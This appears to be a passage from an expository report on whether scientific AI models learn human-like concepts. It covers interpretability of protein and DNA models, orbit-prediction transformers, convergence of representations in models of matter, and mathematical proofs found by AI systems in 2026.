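A *protein language model* learns from sequences alone, by predicting hidden amino acids. Such models still learn a good deal about protein shape. In some, up to 63 percent of the strongest attention weights link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports this correlation but cautions that it doesn't prove the models use structure to make their predictions.

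To find concepts without choosing them in advance, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, from which it can rebuild the activations. For any one input, nearly all the numbers are zero. Each number is a candidate *feature*, and researchers try to name it by looking at the inputs that make it active. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of expanding 480 units to 20,000.

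Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlate strongly with known biology, covering up to 143 concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons per layer matched a known concept as clearly. If both feature and concept maxima come from the same layer, there are about 18 features per concept, so the model probably divides biology more finely than the labels do. One human category, such as "binding site", may correspond to many features that each respond to it in a different protein family. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) reports that ESM-2 has features specific to one family as well as more general ones.

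There is no single reliable figure for the share of features that match annotated biology, because it depends on how close a match has to be, how many features the autoencoder has, and how complete the labels are. Comparing models is more informative. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* found that 78 percent of features converge between ESM-2 and the larger ESM-3, against 14.2 percent by chance, and that these features account for nearly all the functional knowledge in the models. So most of the features found in only one model have little connection with any known function.

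That is some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but both models come from the same family and learned from similar sequences. Two models can also share a concept that people don't have. The overlap with known biology is better evidence that the models share concepts with us.

### Evo 2 and the tree of life

Evo 2, a counterpart to ESM-2 for DNA, learned to predict the next letter in genomes from every branch of life. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that the work has appeared in *Nature*. The model's developers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and found features for concepts that biologists also use, which the model had learned without labels: genes, common structural elements of proteins, and exons and introns (the coding and non-coding stretches within a gene). The exon and intron features also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data.

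The label "viral DNA" can be misleading for one feature, because it only approximately describes what the feature covers, which is places where viral DNA is normally found. The feature responds to prophages, which are viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA, and to *spacers*, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. When the developers scrambled the spacers so that no viral sequence was left, the feature still responded. They take this as a sign that the model associates spacers with viruses and hasn't merely memorised viral sequences.

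Interpretability researchers have also found that Evo 2 represents how closely species are related, although nobody gave it an evolutionary tree. They averaged the model's activations over many stretches of each species' genome. These averages lay along a curved surface, and distances along the surface tracked distances on the evolutionary tree.

DNA composition could be a simpler explanation for the result. Related species tend to have similar composition, for example in how often the letters G and C occur, and averaging over a genome preserves that similarity. A model that tracked only composition would place most species roughly where the tree does, but it would put distant relatives with similar composition too close together. Comparing such pairs would show whether Evo 2 has the biologists' concept of common descent or only an approximation of it. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary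 Reasoning* gives some reason for caution, since it found that existing protein models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees on a benchmark designed to test this.

In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Weimin Wu (2026) trained a separate model on DNA from environmental samples and found a strong linear correspondence between its representations and Evo 2's. This suggests that Evo 2's representations aren't an accident of one training run, though some of the agreement could also come from a shared reliance on DNA composition.

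### Features that nobody has labelled

Many features match nothing in the databases, but they are not necessarily concepts that people lack. A specialist might immediately recognise a pattern that no curator has entered. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the standard catalogue of short functional motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries by 2025, because identifying one takes a lot of laboratory work.

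The same thing happens with whole proteins. About half the genes of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have no known function, and biologists call them "dark matter". Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes using a protein language model to look for phage proteins that were new to science. Most of the candidates turned out to be familiar types that the usual annotation methods had missed. Biohub says that much of the biology its models have mapped has never been annotated. That is probably true, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the biology is unfamiliar.

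An unlabelled feature may also be a fragment of a larger pattern or an artefact of the autoencoder rather than a concept. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, say it is hard to identify at scale which features are coherent enough to use. They check features against more than 20 sources of annotation and the local structure of the proteins. A plausible automatic label can also make an incoherent feature look like a known concept. This is a risk with Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, which comes with an autoencoder of 16,384 features and descriptions written by an AI agent.

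A feature would be good evidence of an added concept if experts could say what it responds to, no existing concept predicted its activity nearly as well, and it correctly predicted the outcome of an experiment. Biologists can run the last test more easily than chess players can, because they can change the residues that make a feature active and measure what happens to the protein. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* therefore treats a feature as a hypothesis if it helps to predict a protein's properties but has no known function.

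One such hypothesis concerns nanobodies, small antibodies related to those of camels and llamas. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with a high melting temperature. Some responded to known stabilisers, such as disulfide bonds, and others to residues that nobody had linked to stability. The paper calls these residues candidates. Mutating them and measuring the melting temperature would show whether the model has learned something new about stability.

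### An Alzheimer's signal read from a model

The closest thing to a completed case is in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. It concerns Pleiades, a genome model that the company Prima Mente built. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

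Using a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire found that nine features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's. Goodfire had expected the model to rely on changes in methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes, because earlier research had linked those changes to the disease.

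Goodfire then discarded the large model, built a simple formula from 11 measurements of fragment length chosen from 2,478 candidates, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Each score below is the chance that a formula ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurements used | Score on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
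| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Proportions of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease, since the interval around its score excludes chance. But that interval overlaps so much with methylation's that its advantage over methylation is uncertain. The combined formula scored 0.51, close to chance, on a set of Parkinson's patients, so it isn't a general detector of brain disease. Goodfire accepts that fragment length might reflect some other difference between patients and controls, and that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism.

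This is what this report calls a reweighted concept. Biologists knew about fragment length and why certain lengths are common. For example, 147 letters of DNA wind around each of the protein spools that pack it, and lengths near that were especially prominent in the model. But biologists hadn't treated fragment length as important for Alzheimer's. The case still goes further than anything from Go, where professionals learned from the programs' moves and estimates. Here people took an idea from a model's internals, put it into an 11-term formula that anyone can read, and found that it still worked, at least roughly, on patients whose data the model had never been given.

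## Physics models that predict well without the familiar laws

It is easier to say what a model should have learned about planetary orbits than about protein folding. Newton's law of gravitation explains almost all orbital motion in one short equation, while nobody has a short formula for how proteins fold. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the researchers found no sign of the law in the network.

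### A network that predicts orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

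Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its r² was above 0.9999. For predictions 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming that each planet stays where it is.

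This network isn't superhuman. Its data came from Newton's laws, so it could at best match what people already knew, and it captures far less physics than that. The experiment still shows how little of a subject's structure a network may need to predict it well.

### The inductive-bias test

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some answers when the data allow many. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics and has only a few measurements will infer the missing values from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These make up the system's *state*, which determines what happens next. Vafa and colleagues test whether a network infers missing values in the same way.

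MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the simplest version with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" at each turn, and a network learns to predict the next call. The state is the pad the frog is on. If it starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both take it to the second. The test then has five steps:

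1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take a copy of the trained network and train it a little further on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the frog's final pad.
3. Ask it to label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, using a fresh copy each time.
5. Check how often the copies give the same label to two sequences that end on the same pad, and different labels to two that end on different pads.

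Both scores in the last step are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although it always predicted legal calls. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with tiles on a grid of 64 squares. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62. It often failed to distinguish between two boards, especially when they allowed the same legal moves. So its concept seems to be coarser than our concept of a board and closer to "positions that allow these moves", which is all it needs to predict a legal move.

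For orbits, the random labels were numbers calculated from the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the recorded points in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and collected its predictions for other systems. They used *symbolic regression*, a search through possible formulas, to find one that fitted those predictions.

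They did this for five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of them were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Three of the five don't include the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method can find the law when it is there.

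The five formulas are good evidence that the network had no law of gravitation, but they probably don't describe five different laws inside it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but there may be a simpler explanation. All five samples came from one network's predictions after the same extra training. If no short formula fits those predictions, a search will return whichever bad formula happens to suit the points it gets.

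### Objections to the test

One possible problem is that no network could work out the strength of the force from the positions alone. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a sun, but the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by revealing the true force at two moments in each test system, which is enough to work out the constant part of the formula. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. The formula they recovered, F ∝ m₁ · e^(−r), was still wrong.

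The objection that a network can have a concept and fail to apply it is harder to answer. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without labeling it as a force. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. These 2025 models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so their poor estimates can't mean they had never learned it.

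The Othello results raise a similar doubt. The trained transformer did no better than an untrained one on the two test scores. But when both learned to report which colour had more tiles on the board, the trained one was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent. Training on the game had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the scores did not reflect.

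Vafa and colleagues say that their test, unlike a linear probe, is unaffected by how a network encodes the state. This is true for lily pads and Othello boards, where two states are either the same or different. In the orbit version, however, the labels were weighted sums of particular state variables. Those sums might not be simple to express in a network that described the same orbits using other variables, so it could extrapolate badly even if it had lost no information.

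The researchers also acknowledge that someone has to specify the world model in advance. A low score shows that the network doesn't extrapolate as Newton would, but gives little information about what it does instead. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling this network a "foundation model", a term that usually means a large model with many uses. The result doesn't show that every large model lacks physical laws.

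### Kepler's ellipses without Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned this (a linear probe for position had an r² of 0.86). A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

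They trained new transformers on coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added a little noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time Δt

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) · Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of concept:

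| Past positions visible | r² for the force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits better over long periods, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's concepts therefore suited its task better than Newton's, and both sets are familiar to us. Vafa and colleagues' network may also have used a rough version of Kepler's geometry, but nobody has shown this.

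Liu and colleagues' task was easier, with one planet and a sun of the same mass every time. They also relied on probes, which show that a network encodes the force but not that it would use it on a new problem. Vafa and colleagues designed their test to check for such use, and a natural next step would be to run it on the network that takes two positions as input.

### Variables that a program chose for itself

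*Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier program meant to choose its own state variables from raw video, without any coordinates. One example was a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. Textbooks describe its motion with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

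The program first trained a network to compress each pair of video frames into a list of numbers and predict the next frames from that list. It then treated each list as a point and counted the point's close neighbours to estimate how many independent variables the lists contained. Doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie on a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d if there are d variables. A second network then compressed each list to the estimated number of variables.

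Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that the program estimated 4.7 variables for the double pendulum, which the researchers considered close enough to four. Two of the four variables the program then produced loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Chen said the researchers did not yet understand "the mathematical language it is speaking".

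The variables may be less mysterious than they sound. Columbia Engineering also reports that the researchers were confident the four variables were a valid set because the program made good predictions with them. If they were right, the angles and velocities can in principle be calculated from all four variables together, even though two of them match nothing familiar on their own. When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but chose different ones, so any one set is unlikely to be a deep discovery about pendulums. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published with the study, Kramer adds that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them.

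In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, Zhang and Lipson (2024) brought the variables closer to human ones without giving the program any physics. They rewarded it for choosing variables that change smoothly over time and whose next values are easy to predict. The new variables shared more information with the textbook ones, and short formulas could describe them. The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.02, compared with 3.52 when they reran the earlier method. This suggests that the first program's variables looked strange mainly because it had not been rewarded for choosing simple ones.

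The estimates are less reliable for systems without textbook variables. Chen and colleagues' program found 24 variables in a video of a fire and eight in one of an air dancer, the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships. Zhang and Lipson's program found about eight for the fire and 3.6 for the air dancer.

### Many descriptions of one system

Prediction alone can't determine which variables a program should use. A map can give a ship's position as 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of a lighthouse. These are *Cartesian coordinates*, x and y. It can also give the distance and direction from the lighthouse, which are *polar coordinates*. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 kilometres, and the direction is about 53 degrees north of east. Either pair can be worked out from the other using

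x = r · cos θ and y = r · sin θ

Which pair is simpler to use depends on how the ship moves. If it circles the lighthouse at a steady speed, r stays constant and θ changes at a constant rate, while x and y both swing back and forth. But you can predict the ship's position equally well with either pair.

There are endless other choices of variables. For example, let u = x + y³ and v = y. These would be awkward for navigation, but they lose no information, because y = v and x = u − v³. More generally, suppose a rule F takes a system's state s to its next state. For any reversible translation h, the new variables h(s) follow their own rule, which is to translate back, apply F and translate again, and it makes identical predictions. If the translation is smooth in both directions, the number of variables also stays the same. So a program could find the same number of variables each time it restarted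 and still choose different ones.

Some alternative descriptions leave out information that the familiar variables contain. Zhang and Lipson say that a single pendulum's kinetic and potential energies can replace its angle and angular velocity, but the two energies don't specify the direction of motion. A pendulum swinging away from the bottom has the same energies as one swinging back through the same point at the same speed, and a moment later the two will be in different places.

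A description can also be equivalent in one setting and fail in another. For a planet orbiting a single star of known mass M, we can convert its position and velocity into the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse and the planet's place on it, and then back again. For example, the ellipse's half-length a follows from the planet's distance r and speed v:

1/a = 2/r − v²/(G · M)

If a second star passes nearby, the planet leaves its ellipse. Newton's law still predicts the planet's path once we add the second star's pull, but a network that can only continue ellipses will get it wrong. The network's concept of an orbit matched ours when there was one star, but only approximates it in other cases.

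This suggests a way to tell a harmless redescription from a concept that will fail. Researchers could fit a translation between the machine's variables and ours on ordinary cases, such as gentle swings of the double pendulum, then test it on unusual ones, such as violent swings. If the translation still works, people can use it to state goals and interpret results, however odd the variables look. If it fails, either the machine's variables were tracking something else or the translation was too crude. Trying a more flexible translation would help determine which.

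### Do models of matter converge?

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of agreement among 59 models with different designs. This might seem surprising, since restarting one program is enough to change its variables. Some of the models read a molecule as a string of letters, and others received the positions of its atoms and predicted energies and forces. The rest were protein models and general language models.

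The researchers ran the same structures through the models and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output. Their main measure, *centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment* (CKNNA), is high when structures that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. Two models can therefore score well even if no single activation in one matches any in the other, just as two maps can show the same towns as neighbours while using different coordinates.

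Models that read strings of letters agreed somewhat with models that used atomic positions, and this agreement was stronger than that found between language and vision models. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one, a large model from Meta. This is what the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

Part of the trend may be inevitable, however. The last layer produces the energy prediction, and as models become more accurate, their predictions approach the same correct values. Their last layers must then share at least that information, even if the models compute it differently. Comparing earlier layers would be a better test. MACE-OFF was also an exception to the trend, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models.

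Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the models that use atomic positions on large molecules, which were unfamiliar to most of them because they had trained on materials such as crystals. Nearly all the models performed poorly and produced similar activations that left out important information. The activations also grouped by model design. On familiar materials, the weak models had differed from each other, and the activations had grouped by training data. So agreement between models isn't enough to show that they have found the right concepts, since they may all be missing the same information.

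Other researchers disagree about how similar these models are, even on familiar inputs. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes such models as organising chemistry in distinct ways. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between a model called MACE and some versions of another called Orb-v3, whereas Li and Walsh (2026) found that the two have almost no neighbours in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* recommends checking whether the trend with accuracy holds under other measures.

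The models could also agree because of information people gave them. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) notes that two models given each atom's atomic number may agree simply because both reflect the periodic table. They would then share a human concept that neither had discovered.

None of these comparisons tests whether the models share concepts with people, but *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) did test this for Walrus, a large model that simulates many kinds of physical system. The researchers recorded the model's activations for contrasting situations, such as flows with and without vortices, and subtracted one set from the other to get a concept vector. Adding the vortex vector during a simulation created vortices, and subtracting it removed them. Another vector strengthened or weakened diffusion, the gradual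 spreading of a substance.

Vectors from one physical system also worked in others, which is the kind of evidence missing for the orbit network. The transfer suggests that Walrus uses something close to our general concepts of a vortex and of diffusion, instead of separate patterns learned for each system. But the researchers chose the contrasts, so this method can only confirm concepts that people already have.

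## Whether mathematicians can follow the proofs AI found in 2026

The networks discussed so far each do one job, such as playing Go or predicting orbits, but the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 also write prose and code. After OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Unlike a move in Go, which only has to be strong, a proof has to justify every step, so people can at least inspect it.

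People can check a proof without understanding why it works, and they can understand it without knowing which concepts led to it. For example, you can prove that 8,051 isn't prime by writing 83 × 97, and anyone can check the multiplication. One way to see why those factors work is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7². A difference of two squares can always be factored, in this case into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But the person who found the factors may have missed this and tried one prime after another.

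### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a few input numbers into the same number of outputs, using only addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the region around each input. Where it isn't zero, nearby inputs give different outputs, so you can work backwards from output to input if you know roughly where the input was. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can work backwards from the output alone.

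Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in July 2026 that disproves this. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map turns the inputs x, y and z into three outputs:

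u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output which input produced it. This disproves the conjecture for three variables, and so for any larger number. The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable and still open for two.

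In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the formula looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way. The determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and here they all cancel. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients, so there are far more conditions to satisfy than coefficients to choose. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

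Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao wrote up using as little advanced algebra as he could. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example,

t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 = (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

The linear factor could be any of the three brackets, with the other two multiplied together as the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same cubic, so you can't work backwards in general. But you can if you know roughly where you started. Suppose the linear factor was t − 1 and someone changes the cubic slightly. Its roots move slightly too, and the one still near 1 belongs to the linear factor.

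This fails if the linear and quadratic factors share a root, because you then can't tell which factor a nearby root belongs to. A standard quantity called the *resultant* is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so Tao excludes such cases by requiring it to equal 1. This requirement also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other, which would leave the product unchanged.

The linear and quadratic polynomials together have five coefficients. Requiring the resultant to equal 1 removes one degree of freedom, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another, which leaves three. For a counterexample, the set of remaining inputs must also be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and most sets defined by equations like these are not. There are essentially three ways to restrict the cubic, and one of them works. Tao proves this by calculation and recovers the original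 formula up to trivial changes of variable. He says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why it works.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen offer another partial explanation in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They show that some simple properties account for which products of variables appear in the formula, but they do not explain its coefficients.

Mathematicians therefore understand most of the counterexample in terms of familiar concepts, and can check the rest. People worked out the explanation afterwards, so it doesn't show that Fable thought of multiplying polynomials. If brute force is as unlikely as Tao thinks, Fable probably used some structure to find the map, but his post doesn't describe it.

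### A faster algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

Two problems in computer science have a better record of how people turned a model's work into something they understood. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of only slight improvements, researchers hypothesized that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

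*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The algorithm lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps, and that estimate leaves out enormous constant factors, so the algorithm may be useless in practice for now.

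An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm, first for average cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input during the session.

The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two thin matrices. Suppose X has N rows and D columns, and Y has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, and you want only N²/√D of them. Computing those entries one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and the best earlier methods for computing the whole product take slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, provided that N is at least D^18, which is about 69 billion rows when X has only four columns.

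Most of the algorithm's ingredients were decades old. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be split into blocks, and those blocks into smaller blocks, so repeating his method creates a tree of smaller and smaller calculations whose "leaves" are the final multiplications. Arnold Schönhage later found an identity that computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications, and Don Coppersmith used it to multiply thin matrices. The new idea is to skip every branch of Coppersmith's tree that isn't needed to compute any of the wanted entries.

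This saves much only if each entry needs few leaves of its own. With Schönhage's identity, each entry has only one leaf to itself and shares the rest with many other entries, so all the wanted entries together need only about N²/D^(1/18) leaves.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The specialists knew the technique and Schönhage's identity but hadn't combined them successfully, so the discovery, like AlphaGo's shoulder hit on an unusual line, is closer to reweighting a known concept than adding a new one. It is unclear how the model chose Schönhage's identity.

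The main algorithm in the paper is essentially the model's, with a different presentation and different numerical settings. The model also converted a related triangle-finding problem into matrix multiplication in its own way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced this with published conversions, which researchers had designed to show that problems were hard. They avoided specialist terminology so more readers could follow the argument, and left out more complicated versions with slightly better exponents.

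They also extended the algorithm to answer questions about entries chosen later, and used this version to refute three more conjectures for very thin matrices. Applying an idea to a new problem is better evidence of understanding than checking each line of a proof. But this work is an imperfect test of what people can do alone, because they used Claude to check details and help with the writing. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model verified its main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

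### Known ideas in new combinations

Experts have described another of the year's major results, an OpenAI model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in similar terms. The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's important zeros lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, and says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the strip around that line. The proof was one of 377 results OpenAI announced on 6 October.

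Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI's proof instead relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques it partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". These assessments are fairly strong evidence that the proof introduces no new concepts, because they come from specialists who had worked through the argument.

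For most of OpenAI's October results, outsiders would have to work out for themselves which steps required new ideas and which were already known. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain this, and criticises OpenAI for releasing hundreds of results without proper attribution. A reader who doesn't recognise a step from an old paper may therefore think the AI invented it.

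The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May also used established mathematics from a distant field. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model showed that it can grow faster than that. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used another model to translate it into 1.2 million lines of Lean. The code includes proofs of difficult theorems in global class field theory, a long-established part of number theory, but the argument could still contain a new concept elsewhere.

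In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. They were able to simplify the algorithm, which suggests that they understood it, but this doesn't show whether its ideas were new.

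### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a proof that people could check long before they could explain it. Alpöge, working with Claude, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million separate definitions and results.

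Mathematicians could know that the proof is correct without reading all this. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof's logic. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

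None of these checks explains the argument. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that some mathematicians said, before the proof existed, that they just wanted to read it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

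Progress since then has been quick but incomplete. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, used several AI models to write a draft guide to the proof, covering only the zeta function. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to 13 statements, none of which it fully proves. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems.

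| Version of the proof | Length | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17 million lines | Complete and checked |
| Alpöge's written version | More than 250,000 pages | Not released |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Main inequality unproved |
| Sernau's readable Lean edition | About 300,000 lines | Complete and checked |
| Sernau's compact Lean edition | About 76,000 lines | Complete and checked |

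The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the original length was very weak evidence of how unfamiliar the ideas were. Lean proofs are also long because the code has to prove every established theorem that isn't already in Mathlib, where a human author would just cite it.

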